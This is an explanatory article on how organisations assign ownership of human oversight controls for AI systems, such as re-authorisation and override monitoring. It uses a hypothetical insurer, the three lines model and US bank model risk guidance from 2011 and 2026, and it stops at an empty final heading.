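# Who owns human oversight controls for AI: the division between AI governance, operational risk and business units

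## Oversight controls and the teams that share them

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort insurance claims, read medical scans or screen job applicants commonly promise that people will supervise the system. They keep that promise through oversight controls, which are defined, repeatable procedures that let people check, limit, correct or stop an AI system in use. An insurer might require a senior manager to reauthorise a system twice a year, or count how often staff reject its recommendations.

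Even a simple procedure like this needs work from several teams. One team writes it, another carries it out, someone else reads the results, and the manager with the authority to switch the system off may work in a different department from all of them. This raises the question of who owns the control. The control owner is the named person accountable for ensuring that the control exists, works, and is repaired when it fails. The control operator is the person or team that carries it out day to day, and need not be the owner. An organisation has an ownership gap when no one is responsible for a task the control needs, or when several teams each believe another team is responsible for it.

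### What makes a procedure a control

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines policies, procedures and control activities separately in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). A policy is a statement by managers or their overseers of what they expect people to do. A procedure is the set of actions that carry out the policy. A control activity is an action that management establishes specifically to reduce a risk to an acceptable level. Under these definitions, "A person will review every high-value claim" is only a policy. It becomes a control once the organisation has decided who reviews the claims, what they check and record, and what happens to a claim when the reviewer disagrees with the system.

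*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. They write that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a way to do so that is available at that moment and not too burdensome. Being present at every decision does not make a claims handler an overseer if they accept two hundred recommendations a day, cannot see the photographs behind them and lack the access rights to change the result. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight of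 this sort creates an illusion of control, because people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

Their framework draws on earlier research in several disciplines, and they tried a template based on it in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They tested whether people could use the template to document oversight, but not whether doing so reduces harm. The hiring case had two formally designated overseers, and documenting their roles revealed a risk that responsibility would become diffused between them.

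### Re-authorisation, step by step

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system for triage, the industry's term for sorting claims. The system reads each new home-insurance claim and recommends immediate payment, ordinary handling, or referral to fraud investigators. Claims handlers see the recommendation and can change it. The insurer re-authorises the system every six months, and each authorisation ends on 31 March or 30 September.

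Re-authorisation is a scheduled decision on whether an AI system may keep operating with its present powers. It needs a date, evidence, a decision-maker and a stated consequence if no one decides. At the invented insurer, the AI governance manager collects the evidence during September: error rates from a sample of claims that handlers have re-sorted by hand, customer complaints, changes to the model since March, and unresolved faults. The chief operating officer then reviews the file and can renew the permission, narrow it (for example, by withdrawing the fraud route) or end it. If the chief operating officer has not signed by 30 September, the system stops recommending routes and handlers sort the claims themselves.

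Information security has worked this way for years. The *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has an "authorizing official" accept or refuse the risk of running a system. The official reviews a package of security and privacy plans, assessment reports, and a plan of action with milestones, according to CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a web edition of the NIST control on authorisation. These are security documents, so an organisation that uses the procedure for AI has to add its own evidence about errors and how people use the output.

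Under the NIST texts, an organisation can also choose between giving a permission an end date and moving to "ongoing authorization", in which the official reviews fresh monitoring data at a set frequency. *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide by the software company Rise8, quotes the NIST wording that the official determines at each review whether the risk of continued operation remains acceptable. Continuous monitoring keeps the package up to date and, according to the NIST text reproduced by CSF Tools, a robust programme reduces the need for separate re-authorisation.

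An authorisation with an end date expires even if everyone forgets about it, and anyone who then keeps the system going is acting without permission. When an authorisation has a review frequency instead, and the official misses the September review, the old permission stands unless the organisation has written down what happens next. Refusal is easier to handle because, according to an unofficial summary of the framework by Rolling Thunder Security, a system without authorisation cannot operate until its owners have fixed the deficiencies. The organisation needs a separate rule for missed reviews, and a person with the technical access to carry it out.

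### Override monitoring, step by step

An override is a person's decision to reject, change or reverse an AI system's output. The word can cause confusion between teams because auditors already use it differently. GAO lists "management overrides of internal control" among the limits of any control system, meaning that managers can bypass a control. That is nearly the opposite of a claims handler correcting an AI system's output.

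Override monitoring means recording and analyzing overrides to learn whether the system and its human reviewers work as intended. Each time a handler at the hypothetical insurer finishes with a recommendation, a log records the system's proposed route, the handler's chosen route, the handler's name and the time. The log includes accepted recommendations because a count of overrides means little without the number of chances to override. The handler also selects a reason for each override, so that an analyst can more easily tell whether the system or the reviewer was at fault. The possible reasons are that the system missed a document, misread the policy terms, or lacked something the customer said on the telephone.

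The override rate then needs thresholds, and the insurer has set two. Someone must respond if handlers change more than 15% of routes in a month or fewer than 2%, because a very low rate may mean either that the system is accurate or that handlers have stopped checking. These thresholds make the override rate a key risk indicator, a measure that someone must report and act on when it crosses a set limit. Each report needs a named recipient and a specified action for that person to take, such as suspending one route or calling in the supplier.

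Gaube and colleagues give a medical example in which different people take these steps. A radiologist decides that an AI reading of a scan is wrong and overrides it. Clinical safety officers review the pattern across many scans. A radiology governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues call work on single outputs "real-time" oversight and work on the system as a whole "systemic" oversight. They also describe a "compliance" layer, which enforces regulations and contracts. The distinction matters for ownership because a claims handler who corrects every bad recommendation protects only the customers on those claims. The same fault keeps producing bad recommendations for everyone else until someone who can change the system learns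 of it.

### The teams and their records

The business unit is the part of the organisation that uses the AI system in its work and is responsible for the results. At the invented insurer, it is the claims department. Its people know what a good decision looks like, and they hold the claim files, the override log, the complaints and the handlers' training records.

An AI governance function sets the organisation's AI policy, keeps its list of AI systems and runs the approval process for new uses. It also keeps records of approvals, including any conditions, and the re-authorisation files. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), the UK government's guidance for public bodies, describes an equivalent role, the "AI governance officer", who is responsible for implementing and overseeing the organisation's AI processes and policies and ideally leads a multidisciplinary team. The toolkit also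 recommends policies for an inventory of AI models and encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks.

The operational risk function oversees the risk of loss from failed processes, people, systems or outside events. AI is one of many risks it covers, alongside payment errors, power cuts and employee fraud. The team usually keeps a record of incidents and losses, the key risk indicators, and a risk register, which lists each risk with a score, an owner and a planned response. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* describes a typical scoring method, in which a team rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each and multiplies the two ratings. For example, a fault with a likelihood between 20% and 50% scores 3 and a loss of £50,000 to £200,000 also scores 3, so the risk scores 9 out of 25.

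That toolkit names eight roles, from senior leaders and data teams to lawyers and end users, but none is a separate operational risk team. Instead, it includes a question for each department: what risk controls already exist, and how does AI risk management connect to them? A department that skips this question may find that one team holds the override report and another holds the risk register.

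Model risk management developed in banking as a way to validate and monitor quantitative models and limit their use. Validators check whether a model's method is sound and its data fit for purpose, and they keep a model inventory, validation reports and a list of restrictions. An AI system that scores claims is also a quantitative model, so it can appear in both their inventory and the AI governance list, possibly with a different owner in each. Many organisations outside finance have no model risk team.

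Internal audit independently checks whether governance, risk management and controls are adequate and effective. Auditors keep their audit plans, test results and findings, and they follow up on whether managers have fixed the problems they reported. They see all the other teams' records, but only during an audit.

### The three lines model

Banks, insurers and many other large organisations divide this kind of work according to the three lines model. The first line runs the business and manages its risks, the second sets standards and challenges the first, and the third audits. The model was called the "three lines of defence" until 2020, when the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' international professional association, restated it and dropped "of defence". The IIA (2020) explained in its 20 July announcement that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities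 as about defence.

The restatement has six principles. A governing body, usually a board, answers to stakeholders for the whole organisation. It delegates work and resources to management and establishes an internal audit function. Management has first-line and second-line roles, while internal audit has the third-line role and stays independent of management. All three are supposed to align their work and exchange reliable information so that the organisation creates and protects value.

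Under the IIA's 2020 text, second-line staff provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, but "responsibility for managing risk remains a part of first-line roles". On that reading, the claims department is still responsible for the risk that its triage system misroutes claims, even if the company has an AI governance team.

The IIA describes the lines as roles and cautions against reading them as boxes on an organisation chart. One team, or even one person, can have both first-line and second-line duties. An AI governance team that writes standards and questions the claims department is doing second-line work. If it also runs the override dashboard every month, it is doing some first-line work too. Jayant Kumar Dash, a former executive director of the Reserve Bank of India, compared the change with road markings in CAFRAL's *Compliance and Risk*, a keynote speech to bank compliance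 and risk officers in November 2025. He said that solid white lines had given way to dotted ones. Dotted lines are more flexible, but they also make it easier for two teams to each assume that the other is responsible. Dash listed "fuzzy ownership" among the signs of badly coordinated assurance.

Internal audit is the team most separate from management. To protect their independence, auditors do not make management decisions or give assurance on activities they are, or recently were, responsible for. If the insurer's auditors helped run override monitoring last year, someone else has to test it this year. Second-line teams are never as independent. The IIA regards them as part of management whatever their reporting lines, even where a regulator requires the chief risk officer to report directly to the board.

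The IIA replaced the 2020 paper on 8 July 2026 with a new statement addressed mainly to boards, according to its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new statement keeps the core structure and that first-line roles "design and operate processes and controls". This is slightly awkward for AI, because one would expect the AI governance function, which writes the policy, to design the oversight too. One workable reading is that AI governance sets the minimum that any control must meet and the business unit designs a procedure that meets it. Organisations need to write this division down, because otherwise each team can reasonably argue that design belongs to the other.

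### Six tasks in one control

Because the work on a control is divided, it helps to ask who owns each of six tasks: designing the control, setting the threshold, operating it, receiving the reports, acting on them, and testing whether the whole control works. Receiving reports and acting on them should be listed separately, although a single sentence in a procedure often covers both. GAO similarly uses separate headings for reporting, evaluating and taking corrective action on faults in internal control generally.

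The table applies the six tasks to the invented insurer. The second column is based on each team's usual work and the three lines model. Practice varies, and the IIA leaves it to each organisation's management and governing body to assign roles.

| Task | Team that usually holds it | Re-authorising the triage system | Monitoring overrides of the triage system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | AI governance sets the minimum; the business unit fits it to the work | AI governance fixes the six-month cycle and the contents of the file | AI governance requires a log with reasons; the claims department builds it into the handlers' screen |
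| Set the threshold | Operational risk, or model risk management where it exists, within limits from senior leaders | Operational risk states the error rate above which renewal needs conditions | Operational risk sets the band of 2% to 15% |
| Operate | Business unit | The claims department re-sorts a sample of claims and supplies the figures | Handlers record overrides; a claims analyst compiles the monthly report |
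| Receive reports | AI governance, with breaches copied to operational risk | AI governance checks the file and puts it before the chief operating officer | The head of AI governance receives the monthly report |
| Act | Business-unit management, or an executive above it | The chief operating officer renews, narrows or ends the permission | Someone suspends a route or has the model corrected; the written procedure has no name here |
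| Test | Internal audit, with model validators for the model itself | Internal audit checks past files and whether the system would really stop on the date | Internal audit checks the log against a sample of claims |

Most rows involve two or more teams, and a task can be missed at each handover between them. Re-authorisation is less exposed to this because its purpose is to reach a decision, so its procedure has to specify who decides. Override monitoring can run for years while accurate figures go to someone who only files them.

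### Owner, operator, approver and tester

Four titles recur in the paperwork for controls: owner, operator, approver and tester. The first two are defined above. The approver is the person or body that accepts the control's design, including its threshold, before the control starts. Approving the control is separate from approving the AI system, and one signature may not cover both. The tester checks afterwards whether the control works, and should be someone who did not build it and does not run it. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends independent testers for AI systems partly to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon a project that has already cost a lot.

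The invented insurer has assigned all four roles for override monitoring. The head of AI governance owns the control, the claims department operates it, the operational risk committee approved the procedure, and internal audit tests it. Suppose that the override rate for the fraud route rises to 19%, above the 15% threshold. The claims department, as operator, must compile the figure and send it. The committee's work ended when it accepted the threshold. Internal audit may confirm that the figure is right, but could not suspend the route without giving up its independence. The head of AI governance is responsible for making sure that the control exists, works and is repaired when it fails. In this case the control worked. It produced a correct warning about the triage system, which belongs to the claims department.

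All four titles apply to the control, so none covers the missing duty, which concerns the AI system. The fraud route can stay open even if everyone performs well. The three lines model suggests that the duty belongs in the claims department, since the first line keeps responsibility for managing the risk. But dozens of people share that role, from handlers to the department's head, so someone has to assign the duty to one of them. That person also needs the authority to act, an understanding of the situation and a feasible action, according to the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for intervention. For an insurer, a feasible action requires enough handlers to sort the suspended claims by hand.

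The usual search for gaps can miss this one. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) quotes professional standards that require the chief audit executive to coordinate with other providers of assurance, partly to highlight "gaps in coverage of key risks". Coverage here means that somebody is checking. Override monitoring at the invented insurer would easily pass, because the claims department reports on it, AI governance reads the report, and internal audit tests the log. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* comes closer to finding the gap, with questions about who is responsible for ongoing monitoring and whether those people have the authority to get the information they need and bring about change.

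## Why a control can end up without an owner

Override monitoring at the invented insurer has an owner, an operator, an approver and a tester, yet no one has the duty to suspend the fraud route. Gaps like this can arise without anyone being careless. There are at least six possible explanations: too many people share the work, teams keep lists of different things, approval ends at launch, override data is kept far from the people who can interpret it, second-line teams avoid daily work to protect their independence, and staff have reasons not to report that review slows them down. Several can be true at once, but they call for different fixes, so each should be tested against evidence that could count against it. The existing evidence is mostly argument, document analysis and small sets of interviews, so it is better at showing how gaps could arise than how often they do.

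### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) wrote that when many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the "problem of many hands". The explanation assumes that a result depends on several people, that each person's part looks small or adequate, and that nobody's duty covers the whole result.

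Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because it would clear everyone involved. He holds people responsible if their actions or omissions helped cause the outcome and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse executives who should have expected that kind of mistake. The insurer's chief operating officer therefore cannot plead ignorance about October's unread override report if they should have known that routine reports often go unread.

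He also accepts that the harm an organisation causes can exceed the sum of its members' faults. He proposes appointing particular people to monitor the organisation's structure and to change it or recommend changes. He notes the irony that this adds more hands, though with more precise duties.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) take a more pessimistic view in *No One to Blame*. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 25 passages in the papers and 23 in the interviews about responsibility spreading across roles and teams. They caution that these counts do not measure how common the problem is. They argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, unless the arrangement changes. Inside one company, the disagreement with Thompson is smaller than it sounds, because giving a named person authority changes the arrangement.

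If controls go unattended because several teams share them, this should happen more often as the number of teams grows. The explanation would look weak if controls run by the claims department alone went unattended as often as those shared by four teams.

### Lists that leave out the workflow

Model validators list models, operational risk lists processes, procurement lists suppliers, and IT lists systems. Each list may name an owner for every entry. But override monitoring is part of a workflow, at the point where the triage system passes a recommendation to a claims handler. The model's owner looks after its accuracy, the supplier's manager looks after the contract, and IT keeps the software running. All three can do their jobs while nobody acts on the override reports.

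This explanation assumes that organisations assign duties by working down their lists and that a control has no entry of its own. Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, describes a similar gap between documentation and practice, where many companies have an AI policy, a review forum and perhaps an inventory, while the system is already part of frontline operations. The article is an opinion piece, and Serine co-founded KLA Digital, which may have a commercial interest in the subject.

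An organisation can easily check this explanation by comparing its lists. If every oversight control already has a named owner on one of them and reports still go unread, something else is the cause.

### A model of missing owners

Iyer's *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (July 2026) applies a related idea to engineering teams that build AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human approval. Software teams usually assign an owner to each component. Iyer argues that they should also assign owners to three "surfaces": the agreed behaviour of the tools an agent uses, the chain of actions it takes, and the boundary where one team's output enters another team's system.

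Iyer found the ownership gaps by scoring three types of team defined in the paper, not by observing actual teams. The types are ordinary software, hybrid, and "AI-native", meaning a team whose main product is an agentic system. Each type has a specified set of owners, tests, alarms, monitoring and powers to intervene. For each failure scenario that a type could face, Iyer gave it 0 to 2 points for each of three abilities: detecting the failure, containing it, and escalating it to someone accountable. A clear owner earns 2 points for escalation, and no owner earns 0. A total of 2 or less out of 6 counts as low coverage.

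In one scenario, a team updates its model so that the average output stays the same but individual outputs vary more. The technical interface looks unchanged, so neither the producing team nor the team receiving its outputs gets an alert (0 points). Once someone finds the cause, the producing team can manually restore the old model (1 point). No one is accountable, because the producing team sees nothing outside its limits and the receiving team sees a strange input that it does not own (0 points). The scenario scores 1 point in total.

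AI-native teams had five low scores out of 15, while ordinary and hybrid teams had none. Four of the five involved a missing owner. When Iyer added owners for the three surfaces and changed nothing else, all five scores rose out of the low band.

That result depends on Iyer's openly stated premise that AI-native teams lack those three owners today. The main findings mostly held across thousands of random changes to the model's other assumptions, but low scores were no longer concentrated in AI-native teams when Iyer removed the premise. Iyer calls the method "synthetic, not behavioral" and says the paper does not claim that real teams behave as modelled. To support the premise, Iyer matched each type of failure to a public incident and consulted three engineering managers, who recognised nearly all the items they rated. This is thin evidence of how teams in general assign ownership.

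Another weakness of the scoring is that it adds the points together, so a named owner can make up for a missing alarm. In the scenario above, a clear owner would raise the total from 1 to 3, which is no longer low, even though nothing would alert that owner. An insurer could improve its score by naming an owner without ever sending that person the override report.

### Approval that ends at launch

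An approval committee typically reviews a proposed system, sets conditions and moves on to the next proposal. Re-authorisation and override monitoring start only when people begin to use the system. These controls have no owner if the committee's involvement ended with its decision and no one formally took over the conditions.

The system also changes after approval. Serine notes that controls tested in January may no longer fit the system in April if the supplier has updated the model or changed how it displays confidence scores. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "diachronic erosion" for the gradual loss of accountability as developers hand over their work, models drift and standards become outdated.

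Published tools for responsible AI also focus more on the period before launch. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, sorted such tools by user and by stage of the system's life. For deployers, the people who put a system into use, their table of validated tools lists 20 at the testing stage and six at the monitoring stage. Whoever takes on monitoring therefore has fewer tools to work with, though this does not prove that monitoring controls lack owners.

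If controls tend to lose their owners at launch, unowned controls should be rarer where the approval document names the person who takes over each condition. It would count against this explanation if they were just as common in those cases, or as common in a system's first month as in its second year.

### Override data without an interpreter

In organisations where security rules restrict who can see which records, operators may produce logs that they cannot fully interpret, and governance leaders may request evidence that they cannot directly access. Shrestha, Harrell and colleagues describe this problem in *Toward Identifying Role-Aligned AI Governance Needs in Mixed-Trust Environments*, a 2026 conference paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. The guidance they reviewed rarely specifies who owns the decision to suspend a system or to accept the remaining risk. They describe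 their analysis as mainly conceptual and have not tested it in working organisations.

The insurer could have a milder version of the same problem. The head of AI governance sees that handlers overrode 1.4% of recommendations in a month, but needs the claim files to find out why, and privacy rules may reserve those files for the claims department. Experienced handlers can judge the files but may never see the monthly figure. Thompson describes a similar mismatch among people who could redesign an organisation, where the people who know about a defect may not be the ones with the power to fix it.

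The insurer could test this by giving an AI governance analyst access to a sample of files and an experienced handler's help for one day a month. If the reports still went unexplained, separation was not the main obstacle.

### The independence dilemma

A second-line team that runs a control may later have to challenge its own work, so a cautious team lets the claims department run it. But the claims department may have no one with the second-line team's expertise in telling a meaningful change in the override rate from chance.

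Thompson sees a tension in oversight generally between independence and detailed knowledge. Overseers need both, but much of that knowledge comes from experience inside the organisation and from colleagues who share information, so knowing more may mean depending more on the people under review.

Interviewees in the magazine Enterprise Risk (2020) also found it hard to keep risk work independent under the three lines model, partly because the first and second lines had different knowledge. Some said that first-line staff did not really think of themselves as a first line. *The three lines of defence*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net, adds that firms struggle to place information security in the model, as well as specialist risk managers who sit with individual business lines. An AI governance team that works closely with the claims department is similarly hard to place.

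However, companies may be reading the model more strictly than its text requires, because the IIA lets one team hold both first-line and second-line duties. The accountancy body ICAEW notes that second-line compliance work is now often automated and runs continuously alongside the first line. If second-line teams can operate controls every day and still challenge them effectively, independence is a poor reason to leave a control without an operator.

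### Reasons not to report

A handler can accept a recommendation in a few seconds, but rejecting it means opening the file, choosing another route and recording a reason. A manager who reports that proper review has halved the number of claims settled each day also faces awkward questions about the savings expected from the system. The manager has to deal with these problems straight away, while most of the benefit of proper review goes to customers.

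This leaves a control unattended only if the company rewards speed and can trace bad news to the person who reported it. Few managers will then volunteer to own override monitoring, and one who already owns it has a reason not to look closely. Nguyen and colleagues found the priority given to profit, speed and efficiency in 23 passages of the literature and 20 of the interviews. Digital Finance Analytics reports a related problem at banks. Its summary of a proposal to reform the three lines model lists misaligned incentives for first-line risk-takers among the model's weaknesses.

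Comparing departments would help here. If those without speed targets leave override reports unread as often as those with them, incentives explain little.

### How a formal reviewer can hide the gap

An organisation that looks for missing owners may stop as soon as it finds a name. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (July 2026), Kasneci and Kasneci warn against treating a reviewer's presence as proof of control. What they call "fictional human oversight" is close to the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues describe. The arrangement looks supervised, but the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. A record of the review is then little evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped a harmful pattern.

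They call their article a perspective piece and don't estimate how common this is, but they suggest ways to find out, such as planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. If hurried reviewers with little formal authority caught most of the planted errors and could get them corrected, the oversight there would be real. They also recommend making a named person responsible for the safety of the whole deployed system, which is close to the duty missing at the insurer.

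After an accident, the reviewer's name can mislead people in a different way. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed for an automated system they had limited control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

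One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Press coverage focused on human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and directed workers to cut corners when testing valves, to save time and money.

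Elish drew on histories and press coverage of accidents, so applying the idea to claims handlers is an analogy. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey of risks, lends it some support by citing research in which human operators took a disproportionate share of the blame for failures. If the insurer disciplines a handler for accepting a bad fraud referral, it may consider the matter closed without asking who should have read the override report.

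### Two failures at the insurer

Suppose the insurer's permission to run the triage system expires on 30 September. The project team that launched the system has disbanded, and a storm has left the claims department with a backlog.

1. In early September, the claims department postpones re-sorting its sample of claims, so there is no current error rate. The task of **operating** the control has failed.
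2. Operational risk has set an error rate above which renewal needs conditions, but no rule for a missing error rate. This is a failure in **setting the threshold**.
3. The AI governance manager notices that the file is incomplete and asks the claims department for the figures again, but does not warn the chief operating officer. The task of **receiving reports** includes passing the file on, and that has not happened.
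4. On 30 September, the chief operating officer makes no decision, having seen no file. The failed task is **acting**.
5. On 1 October, the system continues to recommend routes. The policy says that it must stop, but no one arranged for the software supplier to build in the stop. That is a failure of **design**.
6. Internal audit had checked the signatures on earlier files but never tried letting a permission expire in a test version of the system. The task of **testing** failed months before anyone needed the result.

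Much of this sequence happened because the committee wrote a rule for a future date when it approved the launch, and then left. The lists also contributed, because the stop belongs partly to the policy, partly to the claims process and partly to the supplier's software, and no list includes all three.

The override report fails differently. In October, the claims department raises its daily target, and handlers begin to accept recommendations without opening the files. The override rate falls to 1.4%, below the insurer's 2% lower limit. The log is complete, but there is a failure in **operating** the control because the handlers have stopped doing the review it depends on.

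A claims analyst compiles the report and sends it to the head of AI governance, who files it unread with dozens of others. Breaches should also go to operational risk, but the analyst assumes that AI governance will forward them, so the task of **receiving reports** fails in both functions. **Acting** also fails, because the written procedure names no one to suspend a route or order a check. In its **testing**, internal audit later compares the log with a sample of claims and finds that the numbers match. This confirms that the report is accurate, but internal audit doesn't check whether anyone used it.

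The threshold worked, since 1.4% counts as a breach. But nobody can tell why a rate is low from the rate alone, as Kasneci and Kasneci also warn. Someone has to review the files, and the new target gives the claims department a reason not to suggest doing so.

### When shared responsibility is deliberate

Sharing responsibility can also be a sensible safeguard, because a second person may notice what the first missed. Some specialists would add layers to the three lines model. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, proposes giving supervisors and external auditors a formal role in a bank's system of internal control.

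If two people each miss one problem in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one problem in a hundred. But if both rely on the same faulty report, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the second person adds little. The second person also adds less if each reads less carefully because the other is reading too.

According to Elish, Three Mile Island had at least two of every safety system, but they still failed together. A relief valve jammed open, and the backup water was blocked because workers had accidentally left another valve closed. Misleading readings then led the operators to shut down the remaining pumps. The duplicate systems gave little protection when the people in charge could not see what was happening in the plant.

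Sharing a control therefore works best when each person does the whole task, has a separate source of information and can act without waiting for the other. The insurer could let the head of claims and the head of operational risk each suspend the fraud route, even if the other was absent or reluctant. One could base the decision on the override log, and the other on customer complaints and a separate sample of files.

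Some tasks need joint work instead. Iyer recommends that the producing and receiving teams jointly name an owner for the boundary between their systems. This can work if the owner has authority on both sides. The arrangement is much weaker if the document makes both teams "responsible", because each can wait for the other to act. Renewing the triage system's permission also needs one final decision-maker, however many people contribute evidence. If two executives can each renew it, both may leave it to the other.

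## What financial supervisors ask banks and insurers to assign

Financial supervisors are well placed to close gaps like these because they inspect firms, read their internal files and, in some countries, can penalise executives personally. A supervisor could tell every firm to name the person who renews an AI system's permission and the person who acts on its override rate.

In 2011, US bank supervisors described who should be accountable for a model and asked banks to analyze overrides and review every model at least once a year. The guidance that replaced this in April 2026 contains neither request. Supervisors in Singapore and the United Kingdom start with who is accountable and leave more of the procedure to the firm.

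### The US guidance of 2011

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote the older guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the letter that accompanied it. It covered any method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as credit scores and loss forecasts. That definition would include a machine-learning system that scores insurance claims, but the guidance applied only to banks.

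The agencies anticipated that expert users of "virtually any model" would sometimes override it by ignoring, altering or reversing its output. They asked banks to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how the overridden cases turned out. In their view, a high override rate was often a sign that the model needed revision, as were overrides that consistently improved results.

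Tracking results takes time. Suppose a credit model recommends refusing 100 applicants because it predicts that 15 of them will default, and loan officers approve all 100 anyway. If only four have defaulted by the end of the loans, the officers were probably using information that the model lacked, and the bank should find out what it was. The comparison is harder when officers refuse an applicant whom the model would have accepted, because the bank has no repayment record to check.

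The agencies gave no similar warning about a low override rate, and the 2011 text has no counterpart to the invented insurer's 2% lower limit, which should catch handlers who have stopped checking. The agencies did recognise, however, that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and that their challenges tend to focus on whatever affects their own measured performance or pay. They therefore told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well.

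Separately, a bank was to review each model at least once a year to determine whether it was working as intended and whether its existing validation was sufficient. The reviewer could confirm the earlier validation, suggest updates to it or call for more work. The Federal Reserve's five-page covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), repeats this duty but does not mention overrides.

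An annual review is weaker than re-authorisation because it produces a finding about the model without requiring anyone to decide whether the bank may keep using it. The agencies also did not say what should happen to a model whose review was overdue. The closest thing to an expiry date was an entry in the model inventory for how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. A bank could turn that entry into a deadline by adding its own rule that use stops when the period ends.

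### Who held the duties under the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC divided model risk work into ownership, controls and compliance. Business units were generally responsible for the model risk that came with their strategies. A model owner within the unit had "ultimate accountability for model use and performance", subject to the bank's policies. Risk-control staff measured and monitored the risk, managed independent validation, and reported problems to users and senior managers with a plan for corrective action. They were supposed to have the authority to restrict a model's use. Business units and risk-control staff both had to comply with policy, and internal audit checked that they did.

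This arrangement would have assigned the duty that was missing from the invented insurer's procedure when the override rate on its fraud route reached 19%. The head of claims, as model owner, would have been accountable for the triage system's performance, as well as any duties the department had for the override log. If the head of claims had done nothing, control staff could have restricted the route.

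Some of the work would still have needed an owner. The guidance discusses overrides under validation, which should generally be done by people who neither built nor use the model. This probably means that validators analyse the overrides and users supply the records, but the agencies did not say so explicitly. They also allowed banks to assign risk controls to individuals, committees or both. A committee that meets quarterly is a poor choice for suspending a faulty route, because the fault may need action between meetings.

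### What the 2026 replacement leaves out

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, does not mention overrides or set an annual review.

| Subject | Guidance of 2011 | Guidance of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Document them, evaluate the reasons and track the results | No mention |
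| Review of models in use | At least once a year for each model | Timing and frequency vary with the model and its use |
| Accountability | A model owner, accountable for use and performance | Individuals responsible for key activities; no separate role of model owner |
| Restricting use | Control staff should have the authority | Limits on use remain an option, but no team is given the authority |
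| Model inventory | Includes the people responsible for development and validation, validation dates and the expected period of validity | Includes enough information to understand the risks |
| Internal audit | Assesses the whole framework and checks that validation happens on time | Generally assesses whether practices are rigorous and effective |

The agencies write that sound governance practices "delineate the individual(s) responsible for key activities" from development through validation and monitoring. A bank that follows this guidance should be able to say who monitors a model. But each bank decides which activities are key, so one may name an owner for override monitoring while another does not monitor overrides at all.

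Other parts of the 2026 guidance still support both controls indirectly. Monitoring plans may include procedures for responding to problems after approval. The agencies value feedback from users and still call for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. A model risk team could reasonably argue that it needs override records for all of this, but the agencies no longer make that argument themselves, as they did in 2011.

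There is a good case for dropping the annual review, because a large bank can have many models that hardly affect its decisions, and reviewing all of them every year takes validators away from the important ones. The agencies now let banks treat some models as immaterial and monitor only their performance and whether their use has grown. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, notes that the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual validation.

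The drawback of a risk-based schedule is that someone has to decide how often to review each model and increase the frequency when the model becomes more important. This task can also lack an owner. If the person who classified a model as immaterial has changed jobs, the bank may not notice that a lending team now relies on it every day.

The new guidance also carries less weight in an examination. In 2011, the agencies told all banks to make their policies consistent with the "supervisory expectations" in that year's guidance. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that stopped analysing overrides would therefore not be criticised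 for that alone, but it might still face action if a neglected model put the bank at risk.

Banks can keep their existing practices. Policies written under the 2011 guidance remain in place until a bank changes them, and banks had fifteen years to build the reviews into their routines. The effect on ownership will depend on how many banks use the new freedom, and in which parts of the business.

### Systems outside the 2026 guidance

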